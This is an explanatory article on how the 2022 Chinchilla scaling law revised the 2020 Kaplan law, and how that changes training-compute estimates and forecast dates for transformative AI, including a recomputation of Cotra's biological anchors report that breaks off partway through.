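# How the 2022 Chinchilla scaling law changed estimates of the compute needed for transformative AI

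## How a training-compute estimate for transformative AI uses a scaling law

A scaling law for language models is a fitted formula that predicts a model's performance from its size, the amount of text it is trained on and the computation used to train it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a developer with more computation should put most of it into a larger model. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that the developer should increase model size and training text in equal proportion. Their result is known as the Chinchilla scaling law, after the model they trained to test it.

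Forecasters had begun using the Kaplan law to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI system that transforms the world economy, and from that, when someone could afford to train one. Replacing the Kaplan law with the Chinchilla law raises some of these estimates and lowers others, depending on what the forecaster holds fixed.

The forecasts concern transformative AI. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a post for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The post's longer definition lists systems that would probably qualify, including an AI that could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology of that importance. Another is an AI that could do the jobs that made up most of the world's full-time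 employment in 2016, or more than half of its wages, at roughly the cost of the people now doing them. The term is looser than "artificial general intelligence", since a system with a few very strong abilities and many gaps could still count.

That definition doesn't refer to computation, so to apply a scaling law, a forecaster has to narrow it to something a single training run can produce. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a guide to one of the forecasts, describes the usual choice, a "transformative model". This is one trained model that would affect the world as profoundly as the industrial revolution did if many copies of it ran at once.

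### Parameters, tokens and loss

A language model is a neural network that, given some text, assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The web text that Kaplan and colleagues collected, for example, had about 16 billion words, or about 23 billion tokens. The network computes the probabilities by multiplying and adding numbers, and the adjustable ones are called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters so that the token that actually comes next in the training text gets a higher probability. By convention, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

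Loss measures how badly the model predicts. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, and the overall loss is the average over many tokens. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of 2.3, and at one in five the loss would be 1.6. No model can reach zero on real text, because a sentence can nearly always continue in more than one way. The loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data is the irreducible loss, written E.

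Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls predictably as long as N and D grow together, and that returns diminish when one grows and the other is fixed. A developer therefore has to decide how to divide a compute budget between N and D, and the two scaling laws imply different splits.

### Counting the compute of a training run

The budget is a number of arithmetic operations, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training compute, written C, is the total number of FLOP in a training run. The totals are so large that forecasters mostly speak in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. For example, 10²⁵ FLOP is two orders of magnitude more than 10²³ FLOP.

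For an ordinary language model the total follows from N and D:

C ≈ 6ND

The factor of six combines the forward pass and the backward pass. In the forward pass, the network processes a token, and each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. In the backward pass, the training algorithm works backwards through the network to calculate how a small change in each parameter would have changed the loss. This takes about twice as much compute, or 4 FLOP per parameter, because the algorithm has to calculate how the loss depends on both the parameters and the signals passing between layers.

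The formula leaves out the operations that compare each token with the earlier ones in its context. Kaplan and colleagues calculate that the ratio of these operations to the 2N in the forward pass is the context length divided by twelve times the network's width. For a model with 48 layers, a width of 1,600 and a context of 1,024 tokens, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, that is about 5%.

GPT-3, the model that OpenAI presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), is the standard worked case. It has about 175 billion parameters, and its training took in 300 billion tokens:

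6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3 × 10²³ FLOP

The GPT-3 paper's own figure for the model's training compute is 3.14 × 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP). A machine performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about ten years to do that many. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of training runs, estimates that Grok 4's training took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 1,600 times as much as GPT-3's.

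Researchers still use the formula, with two adjustments for newer models. First, many large models now use a mixture of experts, which routes each token through only a fraction of the parameters, so N counts only that active fraction. *UberWeb* (2026) lists Trinity Large with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and 17 trillion training tokens. That gives 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP; using the full parameter count would overstate it thirtyfold. Second, reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model learns from text it generates itself, takes more compute per token. Generating the text requires an extra forward pass, so *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts at least 8 FLOP per parameter per token for that stage, compared with 6 for pretraining. The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 describe only pretraining.

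A given amount of compute C fixes the product of parameters N and training tokens D, but not the value of either. Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B has 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens. By the formula, its training used 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more than GPT-3's, with about a hundredth of the parameters and 120 times the text.

The split of compute between model size and training text affects how good the model is. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion parameters, but made it a quarter of the size and used more than four times as much text. Chinchilla correctly answered 67.6% of the questions on a broad set of exams, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

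A scaling law gives a model's loss as a function L(N, D) of its parameter count N and its number of training tokens D. For a given amount of training compute C, the compute-optimal N and D are the pair that minimizes L(N, D) while 6ND equals C. The same pair also reaches that loss with the least compute. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) notes that, because C = 6ND, if the best N grows in proportion to C^a, the best D must grow in proportion to C^(1 − a). One exponent therefore determines how a developer should divide any increase in compute between parameters and data.

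### From a compute requirement to a date

Suppose a forecaster has decided that a transformative model would take a certain number of FLOP to train with the methods of a certain year. Three more quantities turn this requirement into a date: how much a developer will spend on one training run, how many FLOP a dollar buys, and how far better methods have cut the compute needed for the same performance. The last of these is algorithmic progress. The forecast date is the first year in which

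spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain ≥ requirement

The Astral Codex Ten blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* looks back at one such forecast and adds the length of the training run as a separate factor, since the same chips do twice as much computation in twice the time.

Spending and prices are the easier quantities to measure. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the cost of the largest training runs has been rising 3.5-fold a year, and chip performance per dollar 1.49-fold. Multiplying the two gives 5.2-fold yearly growth in training compute, close to the fivefold growth that Epoch measures directly. The match is partly coincidence, because the chip figure covers only the years since 2023 and the compute figure goes back to 2020.

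Algorithmic progress is much harder to estimate. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, compared over 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a set level of performance halved about every eight months. That is a gain of about 2.8 times a year, with a margin of error from about 1.8 to 5.3. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimated 16 to 60 times a year for models from 2023 to 2025. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, since the second includes improvements made after pretraining, but a forecaster has to put some number into the formula, and the choice can change the forecast a great deal.

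These growth rates also determine how far a revised requirement moves the forecast date. If the left side of the inequality grows by a factor g each year, multiplying the requirement by k delays the date by log k / log g years. With compute growing fivefold and methods improving 2.8-fold each year, g is 14, and multiplying the requirement by ten delays the date by a little over ten months. If the left side only doubles each year, the same revision delays the date by more than three years.

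The scaling law enters this chain only through the compute requirement and does not affect what chips cost or what companies will spend. But discovering a better scaling law is also algorithmic progress, because developers who follow it get the same performance with less compute. Ho and colleagues count the change from the Kaplan law to the Chinchilla law in this way, and so does *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). A forecaster who has already lowered the requirement because of the Chinchilla law will therefore count the same saving twice unless their estimate of algorithmic progress starts after that improvement.

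### Fixed-size and fixed-performance estimates

There are two ways to get the requirement out of a scaling law.

In a fixed-size estimate, the forecaster first chooses the number of parameters independently of the scaling law, then uses the law to calculate how many tokens a model of that size needs. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) uses this method and bases its parameter count on a comparison with the human brain. In a fixed-performance estimate, the forecaster chooses a loss or benchmark score that a transformative model would have to reach, then uses the law to calculate both the number of parameters and the number of tokens. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses this second method.

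An invented example shows how the two can part ways. Let N and D be in trillions, and suppose that the true loss, measured from the irreducible floor upwards, is

1/N + 8/D

In this example, developers at first believe that a model should get 2 tokens per parameter, and they start with a model that has 1 trillion parameters and 2 trillion tokens. Then someone discovers that the best ratio is 8. Under this formula, reaching any given loss takes the least compute when the two terms are equal, which happens when the number of tokens, D, is eight times the number of parameters, N.

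| Estimate | Parameters (trillions) | Tokens (trillions) | Compute (FLOP) | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule, 2 tokens per parameter | 1 | 2 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 5 |
| New rule, same size | 1 | 8 | 4.8 × 10²⁵ | 2 |
| New rule, same performance | 0.4 | 3.2 | 0.77 × 10²⁵ | 5 |

The same correction to the scaling law can raise or lower a compute estimate, depending on what the forecaster holds fixed. If the forecaster assumes that a transformative model has 1 trillion parameters, the model must be trained on four times as many tokens, and the compute requirement quadruples. If the forecaster instead assumes that it has a loss of 5 above the floor, a model less than half the size can reach that loss, and the requirement falls by 36%.

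The fixed-performance estimate falls only if the new rule is more efficient, and using more data per parameter does not guarantee that. Under a rule of 32 tokens per parameter, a model with 0.25 trillion parameters and 8 trillion tokens also has a loss of 5, and training it takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as under the old rule. Above 32 tokens per parameter, the fixed-performance estimate is higher than its old value, while the fixed-size estimate rises with every increase in tokens per parameter.

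*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers deliberately train models on more tokens per parameter than is compute-optimal, because a smaller model takes less computation to run after training. Compute-optimal training minimises only the computation used in training. In the example, the model with 0.25 trillion parameters takes as much computation to train as the one with 1 trillion and performs equally well, but it uses a quarter of the computation for each token it later reads or writes. Qwen3-1.7B, trained on about 21,000 tokens per parameter, is an extreme case.

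The table also shows that the higher fixed-size estimate is for a much better model than the forecaster originally had in mind. With 1 trillion parameters and 8 trillion tokens, its loss is 2 above the floor, compared with 5 for the old model. Whether transformative AI needs that better model depends on why the forecaster chose 1 trillion parameters. If a network of that size is necessary however well a smaller one predicts text, the extra compute is necessary too. If the parameter count only stood in for a level of ability, a smaller model with more training might reach that level with less compute, and the estimate should have come down.

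## The 2020 and 2022 scaling laws and why they disagree

For both laws, researchers trained many small language models with different numbers of parameters and tokens, recorded the losses, and fitted curves that they could extend to much larger models. The 2020 and 2022 curves have different slopes. They are fairly close together at the scale of the experiments but move apart as compute grows, so the disagreement matters most for the very large models in forecasts of transformative AI.

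### The Kaplan law

Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained models with as few as 768 parameters and as many as 1.5 billion on a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The training sets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Most runs lasted 250,000 updates, each of which adjusted the parameters once after processing a batch of about half a million tokens. A run of that length processed about 131 billion tokens, nearly six passes through the whole collection.

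"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) counted a model's parameters without its embeddings, the tables that turn each token into a list of numbers. The loss followed a cleaner trend with this count. As long as data was plentiful, doubling the count multiplied the loss by 0.95.

To find the best split of a compute budget, they looked for the model with the lowest loss at the moment in its training when it had used up that budget. The best model size grew as C^0.88. But half a million tokens per update is more than a small model can use efficiently, so they estimated how much compute each model would have needed with smaller batches. That gave the exponents now known as the Kaplan law (∝ means "grows in proportion to"):

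N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

Under the rule in the 2020 paper "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", a developer with 100 times the compute would train a model with 29 times as many parameters on only 3.5 times as many tokens. In the paper's experiments, larger models reached any given loss after fewer tokens, so developers used compute most efficiently by training a large model and stopping early, at about 10% above the loss it would eventually have reached. By the paper's calculation, this takes 65% less compute than reaching the same loss with a smaller model trained until it has almost stopped improving.

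The paper also contains a separate rule about data, which is easy to confuse with the compute-optimal one because the numbers look alike. A model that sees the same text too many times starts to memorize it and stops improving on new text, a problem known as overfitting. Kaplan and colleagues trained models on subsets of their text until the loss on unseen text stopped falling. To keep the damage from overfitting negligible, they needed at least

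D ≈ 5,000 × N^0.74

tokens of text. Here 0.74 describes how the dataset must grow with model size, whereas the 0.73 above describes how model size should grow with compute. Rewritten in terms of model size, the compute-optimal rule is D ∝ N^0.37, which is far less demanding. For a model with 1 trillion parameters, the overfitting rule gives 3.8 trillion tokens. The compute-optimal rule gives 0.2 to 0.4 trillion, depending on whether one takes the constant from the paper's main text or from its appendix. A forecaster who based a fixed-size estimate on this paper could therefore end up with either of two answers 9 to 16 times apart.

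Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that their trends could not all continue. In their fits, the loss of a compute-optimal model falls with compute C as C^−0.050. But the model's training data grows only as about C^0.26, so the lowest loss the data allows falls only as C^−0.03. If both trends continued, models would eventually predict text better than their training data made possible. The two curves cross at roughly 9 × 10²³ FLOP, with about a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, though these estimates could be off by a factor of ten either way. Kaplan and colleagues expected the laws to break down at or before that point, which they described as many orders of magnitude away. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented the same year, already used about a third of that compute, and Grok 4 used several hundred times the compute at the crossing point. Anyone who applies the Kaplan law to a future transformative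 model is therefore using it well beyond the range in which Kaplan and colleagues expected it to hold.

### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Most had more than 500 million parameters, whereas many models in the 2020 study had fewer than 100 million.

Hoffmann et al. (2022) estimated the best split of compute between model size and training data in three ways. In the first, they trained each model size four times, for lengths that differed by up to a factor of 16, and found which run had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. The best model size grew as C^0.50, where C is compute. In the second, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. Models that were too small or too large for their budget ended with a higher loss, and the best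 size in between grew as C^0.49.

The remaining method was to fit a formula to the final losses of all these runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. Substituting C/(6N) for D and minimizing the loss over N gives the best split, at which αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. N^α therefore grows in proportion to D^β, and since ND grows in proportion to C, N grows as C^(β/(α+β)). The fitted values of α and β were 0.339 and 0.285, which give an exponent of 0.46. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, re-estimated the constants and got an exponent of 0.51, closer to the results of the other two methods.

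All these exponents are near one half, so N and D should grow at about the same rate. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the valley method on two other datasets and got 0.50 for web text and 0.53 for code.

They also tested the two laws directly against each other at 10²¹ FLOP. The Kaplan law called for a model with 4.68 billion parameters and their own for one with 2.86 billion. They trained models close to both sizes, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss. Extending both laws from that budget in hundredfold steps shows how quickly they separate:

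| Compute (FLOP) | Kaplan law: parameters | Kaplan law: tokens | Chinchilla law: parameters | Chinchilla law: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 4.7 billion | 36 billion | 2.9 billion | 58 billion |
| 10²³ | 135 billion | 123 billion | 29 billion | 580 billion |
| 10²⁵ | 3.9 trillion | 430 billion | 290 billion | 5.8 trillion |

Under the Chinchilla law, each hundredfold rise in compute means 10 times the parameters and 10 times the tokens, so the ratio stays at about 20 tokens per parameter. Under the Kaplan law, the ratio falls from about 8 to 0.1 over the range of the table. The Kaplan-optimal model is 1.6 times as large as the Chinchilla-optimal model at 10²¹ FLOP and 14 times as large at 10²⁵ FLOP.

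The large-scale test was the comparison of Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens) with Gopher (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens). Chinchilla's lead on exam questions extended to nearly everything else:

| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
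| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| Natural Questions (factual questions, five examples given) | 24.5% | 31.5% |

Chinchilla scored lower than Gopher on only four of the 57 exam subjects and four of the BIG-bench tasks. The new split does not account for the whole margin, because Hoffmann and colleagues also switched to a newer optimizer (the algorithm that updates the parameters) and stored the parameters at higher precision during training. Together, these changes clearly lowered the loss of a model with 680 million parameters. The researchers acknowledged that Gopher and Chinchilla were their only two comparable runs at large scale, so the stronger evidence for the exponents is the agreement among the hundreds of smaller runs.

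For a fixed-size estimate, the most useful result is their table of how much training a model of a given size should get. These are the figures from the method based on training curves:

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 175 billion | 3.7 trillion | 3.85 × 10²⁴ |
| 280 billion | 5.9 trillion | 9.90 × 10²⁴ |
| 1 trillion | 21.2 trillion | 1.27 × 10²⁶ |

By this table, GPT-3's developers gave it about a twelfth of the text and compute that a model of its size should have had. (The running text of the paper has somewhat higher figures, such as 4.2 trillion tokens for 175 billion parameters.)

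For a model with 1 trillion parameters, the Chinchilla law requires 21.2 trillion training tokens. That is 5.6 times as many as the Kaplan paper's overfitting rule requires, but 50 to 90 times as many as its compute-optimal rule requires. How much the Chinchilla law raises a compute estimate for a model of fixed size therefore depends heavily on which Kaplan rule the forecaster had used.

The result also depends on which of the 2022 methods replaces the 2020 law. By the fitted formula, a model with 1 trillion parameters should be trained on 94 trillion tokens, using 5.65 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Both figures are more than four times those in the table, and at 10 trillion parameters the gap is nearly sevenfold. The gap widens because the formula has the best model size growing as compute to the power 0.46 rather than 0.50, so the ratio of tokens to parameters keeps rising as compute grows. Hoffmann and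 colleagues also saw signs in their data that the best model size grows more slowly at high compute, and warned that their estimates of it might still be too high.

### Why the two studies disagree

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it from zero, then lower it gradually until training ends. Kaplan and colleagues planned this decay for the full 131 billion tokens in every run. After only 10 billion tokens on that schedule, the learning rate is still high, and the model's loss is higher than if the developer had planned to stop there. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that these inflated mid-run losses had distorted the Kaplan law. They showed that a mismatched schedule raises the loss, but did not show that it changes the best split of compute between parameters and training tokens.

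Two studies from 2024 found other causes. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song traced most of the discrepancy to the 2020 law's omission of embedding parameters. An embedding table grows in proportion to the network's width, while the number of other parameters grows with the cube of the width if the network's proportions stay the same.

Suppose the Chinchilla law is true and a model is so small that embeddings make up nearly all of its parameters. Doubling the width doubles the total number of parameters, so the model should be trained on twice as many tokens. The number of parameters outside the embeddings, however, increases eightfold. Someone who counts only those will calculate that compute rose 16-fold (8 × 2) while model size rose eightfold. Since 8 is 16^0.75, they will conclude that the best model size grows as C^0.75, where C is compute,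 although the true exponent is 0.5.

The effect fades in larger models because embeddings are a smaller share of their parameters. Pearce and Song estimate that embeddings account for half of all parameters when the rest of the network has about 10 million, well inside the range that Kaplan and colleagues studied. They used the Chinchilla formula to simulate 20 training runs with model sizes like those in the 2020 study, leaving embeddings out of the parameter count. The simulated exponent was 0.74 with the original Chinchilla constants and 0.78 with the re-estimated ones. They then trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

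In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the 2020 study's method on two datasets, with models of 5 to 901 million parameters, and then changed it step by step. They analysed over 900 training runs in total.

| Method | Exponent of N, OpenWebText2 data | Exponent of N, RefinedWeb data | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
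|---|---|---|---|
| As in the 2020 study | 0.86 | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Last layer counted | 0.70 | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Warmup shortened as well | 0.60 | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimizer settings tuned for each size, no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

The last layer of a language model turns the network's internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. It is as large as an embedding table, and Kaplan and colleagues left it out of their compute totals too. But the last layer takes a great deal of computation, unlike looking up a token's embedding, which takes almost none. If Porian and colleagues had left it out, they would have underestimated compute by about 10% for their largest models and about 90% for their smallest.

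The 2020 study used a warmup of 3,000 updates, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. For the smallest models, the warmup alone was longer than the best total length of training, so they appeared to need more tokens than they do. The fixed batch size had a similar effect, because at half a million tokens per update a small model gets only a few hundred updates. These problems were worst for small models, so they made the best model size appear to grow faster with compute than it does.

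Learning-rate decay made little difference. Matching the decay to the length of each run lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and in the final experiment Porian and colleagues reached the Chinchilla exponent with a constant learning rate. They therefore rejected Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation. Decay lowered the loss substantially but did not much change which split was best. In Pearce and Song's small experiments, switching from the 2020 decay schedule to the 2022 one raised the exponent slightly, from 0.46 to 0.49, where Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation predicts a fall. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 overview, still gives a related explanation, attributing the Kaplan result to measurements taken early in training.

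The two 2024 accounts partly disagree. Pearce and Song attribute the published exponent of 0.73 almost entirely to what Kaplan and colleagues counted. Porian and colleagues start from the unadjusted 0.88. When they tuned the optimizer but left the warmup and the missing last layer uncorrected, they got 0.72, which suggests that those two errors together produced the published figure. Their evidence on the warmup is stronger because they worked at roughly the scale of the 2020 study, while Pearce and Song used about a thousandth of that compute. Both accounts support the Chinchilla exponent. Both also find that the errors behind the Kaplan exponent shrink as models get larger, so forecasters who applied the Kaplan law to enormous models were extrapolating a distortion found mainly in small models.

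The studies also differ on how fast loss falls with compute, which matters for fixed-performance estimates. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a curve with no irreducible loss, in which the loss falls as C^−0.057. In the Chinchilla formula, only the reducible part of the loss, the part above E, can fall, and it falls as C^−0.155, or C^−0.178 with the re-estimated constants. With 100 times the compute, the whole loss falls by 23% on the Kaplan curve, while the reducible part falls by about half in the Chinchilla formula. Pearce and Song showed that this disagreement has much the same cause. When they fitted a curve without irreducible loss to their simulated small models, again without embeddings, the exponents were −0.066 and −0.069, not far from the 2020 value.

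### Tokens per parameter since 2022

The figure of 20 tokens per parameter has held up well under re-analysis. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in the Chinchilla paper differ by up to 15.2% from those implied by the network dimensions it lists. They refitted the law with three versions of the counts and got about 20 each time. They then introduced deliberate errors into the counts. Multiplying every count by the same factor changed the ratio but left it constant across compute budgets. Adding the same number to every count made the ratio change with compute, much as leaving out embeddings did in the 2020 study.

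Other teams have found different ratios, though the evidence is mixed. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that cleaner text shifts the best ratio towards larger models, and found an exponent of 0.578 on OpenWebText2. Porian and colleagues got 0.52 on the same dataset and suspect that DeepSeek's models saw some of the text more than once. The developers of MiniCPM, a family of small language models, found that their models needed more tokens per parameter than Chinchilla, and credited improvements in model design. Porian and colleagues used most of those improvements and still got a result close to Chinchilla's.

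Architecture can matter much more when a model is not a transformer, the type of network used in all the models above and in nearly all large language models. For multilayer perceptrons, a simpler type, Porian and colleagues cite an exponent of 0.35, so data has to grow much faster than model size. They consider it an open question whether the Chinchilla law holds for models that process images. A forecaster who applies 20 tokens per parameter to a transformative model therefore also assumes that it will resemble today's language models.

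There is also doubt about the Chinchilla formula itself. Because it adds a term for parameters to a term for data, extra data is worth the same to a small model as to a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, a study from Meta, found that this isn't so: increasing both together lowers the loss by more than the formula allows. They proposed raising the sum of the two terms to a power k:

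L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

When k is 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. The 2020 paper had a similar interaction between model size and data, but tied the exponents together more tightly. On the largest runs that Videau and colleagues left out of the fit, the new formula cut the average error from 5.2% to 0.7% for their own set of models, but only from 2.5% to 2.3% for another. The choice of formula affects the predicted best ratio of tokens to parameters much more than the predicted loss. At the compute of the largest current models, the two formulas give ratios that differ by a factor of 100. The new formula followed the measured optimum more closely.

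The choice of training runs also affects how well a scaling law predicts loss. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) describes fits to models that all had the same ratio of tokens to parameters. These fits predicted losses at other ratios poorly. The 2020 paper's formula did worse than the Chinchilla formula, with an average R² (a measure of fit, where 1 is perfect) of 0.50 compared with 0.78.

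In practice, developers have moved well past 20. The table includes two models from Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter* data, Nemotron-4 340B and Qwen2-72B, both released in 2024:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
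| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 340 billion | 9 trillion | 26 |
| Qwen2-72B | 73 billion | 7 trillion | 96 |
| Trinity Large | 400 billion (13 billion active) | 17 trillion | 43 (1,300 per active parameter) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 21,000 |

A model moderately smaller than the compute-optimal size can reach the same loss with modestly more training compute. If both exponents in the Chinchilla formula are 0.35, close to the re-estimated values, parameters and data contribute equally to the reducible loss at the optimum. Halving the number of parameters then raises the parameter term by 27%. To restore the original loss, the data term has to fall by the same amount, which takes 2.5 times as many tokens. The smaller model needs 25% more compute to train but half as much for every token it processes afterwards. Its ratio is 100 tokens per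 parameter, about the same as Qwen2-72B's.

For mixture-of-experts models such as Trinity Large, the ratio of training tokens to parameters also depends on whether one counts all the parameters or only those active for each token. Trinity Large looks close to Chinchilla if one counts them all, but extremely overtrained if one counts only the active ones. The 2022 experiments don't settle which count is right, because they included only models that use all their parameters for every token.

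The number of training tokens per parameter directly affects the compute estimate for a model of fixed size. A model that uses all of its 1 trillion parameters for every token needs 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter and 6 × 10²⁶ at 100. Developers choose the higher ratio to save on running costs, so a forecaster who wants the least compute that could train such a model well should use the lower figure.

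## Cotra's 2020 biological anchors estimate, recomputed with the 2022 ratio

The best-known fixed-size estimate is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report that Ajeya Cotra wrote at Open Philanthropy in 2020. The Chinchilla law raises its central estimates because they fix the model's size in advance by comparison with the human brain. How much they rise depends heavily on what the old data rule was, and two people who redid the calculation got answers more than a factor of ten apart.

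In the 1990s, Marvin Minsky, Ray Kurzweil and others estimated the brain's computing power and asked when a computer that powerful would become cheap. Their answers mostly fell between 2010 and 2030. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Cotra said she thought these forecasts had left out the computation needed to find a program that makes such a computer intelligent. For a neural network, that search is training, and the amount of computation it takes depends on how much data the network has to learn from. Cotra therefore needed a scaling law as well as an estimate of the brain's computing power.

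Three of the report's six estimates, the neural-network anchors, use the same formula:

training compute = F × H × K × N^α

F is the number of FLOP the model performs in a "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much as a person does in one second. A language model processes three or four words in a subjective second. N is the number of parameters, and K × N^α is the number of data points the model needs. H is the number of subjective seconds in each data point.

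### From the brain to a parameter count

Cotra starts from her colleague Joe Carlsmith's estimate that matching the brain takes about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. Each fires about once a second, and Carlsmith's central estimate counts each firing as 1 to 10 operations. There are about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so computation inside neurons would change the total only if a neuron did over a thousand times as much as a synapse.

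Cotra then multiplied by ten to get F = 10¹⁶, combining two adjustments. A transformative model might need only a tenth of the brain's computing power, since it wouldn't have to do everything a person can. But Cotra judged that human designs are usually a couple of orders of magnitude worse than evolution's, as cameras are compared with eyes.

The next step converts operations into parameters. A typical neural network performs 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter in each forward pass. Cotra expected 0.1 to 10 forward passes per second to be enough, since a few per second would match human speech and ten would match a fighter pilot's reactions. Together, these ranges give 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model running at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second would have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. Cotra settled on about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, which gives a median of 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters.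 That is slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain and about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 has.

The scaling law plays no part in this derivation and enters only through K and α.

### Data points and task length

Cotra calls H the effective horizon length, which is roughly the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. A model that predicts text gets feedback on every token. OpenAI's system for the video game DOTA reached a high standard with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about twenty minutes. Cotra assumed a horizon of an hour for a model that has to learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does.

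The longest horizons come from an argument about evolution. Cotra thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. She also thought developers would probably have to train this ability into the model, because hand-written training algorithms learn much more slowly than people. It took roughly a generation for natural selection to distinguish a better learner from a worse one, so a single data point for this ability might take months or years.

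The three neural-network anchors divide up this range:

| Anchor | Horizon length | Median horizon | Median training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10³¹ |
| Medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Long horizon | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 10³⁸ |

Each median horizon is about a thousand times as long as the previous one, which explains most of the difference between the compute estimates. The compute medians are rough. Epoch AI's guide to the report gives 10³² for the short horizon and 10³⁷ for the long one.

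A data point is therefore the same as a token only when the horizon is one token long. Cotra estimated that GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens amount to about 3,000 years of reading, or roughly three tokens per subjective second. At that rate, a single data point at the median medium horizon contains as much experience as reading 100,000 tokens. At a horizon of one token, the formula gives about 10 FLOP per parameter per token, not far from the 6 in C ≈ 6ND.

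Cotra assumed that a model with a given number of parameters needs the same number of data points at any horizon, whether each data point lasts a second or a year. This assumption makes it possible to use a scaling law measured on text in an estimate about year-long tasks.

### The 2020 data rule

Cotra centred the exponent α on 0.8, drawing on machine-learning theory and largely on Kaplan and colleagues. The Kaplan paper gives two data rules, and only the overfitting rule, with an exponent of 0.74, comes close to that value. Using the compute-optimal rule would have made Cotra's exponent less than half as large.

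The level of the data requirement needs its own input, because an exponent determines only how fast the requirement grows. Lukas Finnveden, who rebuilt this part of the model in Guesstimate, a spreadsheet for uncertain quantities, listed both inputs:

- α has a normal distribution with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2.
- A model with 1 trillion parameters needs a median of 10^11.2 data points, or about 160 billion, with a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude.

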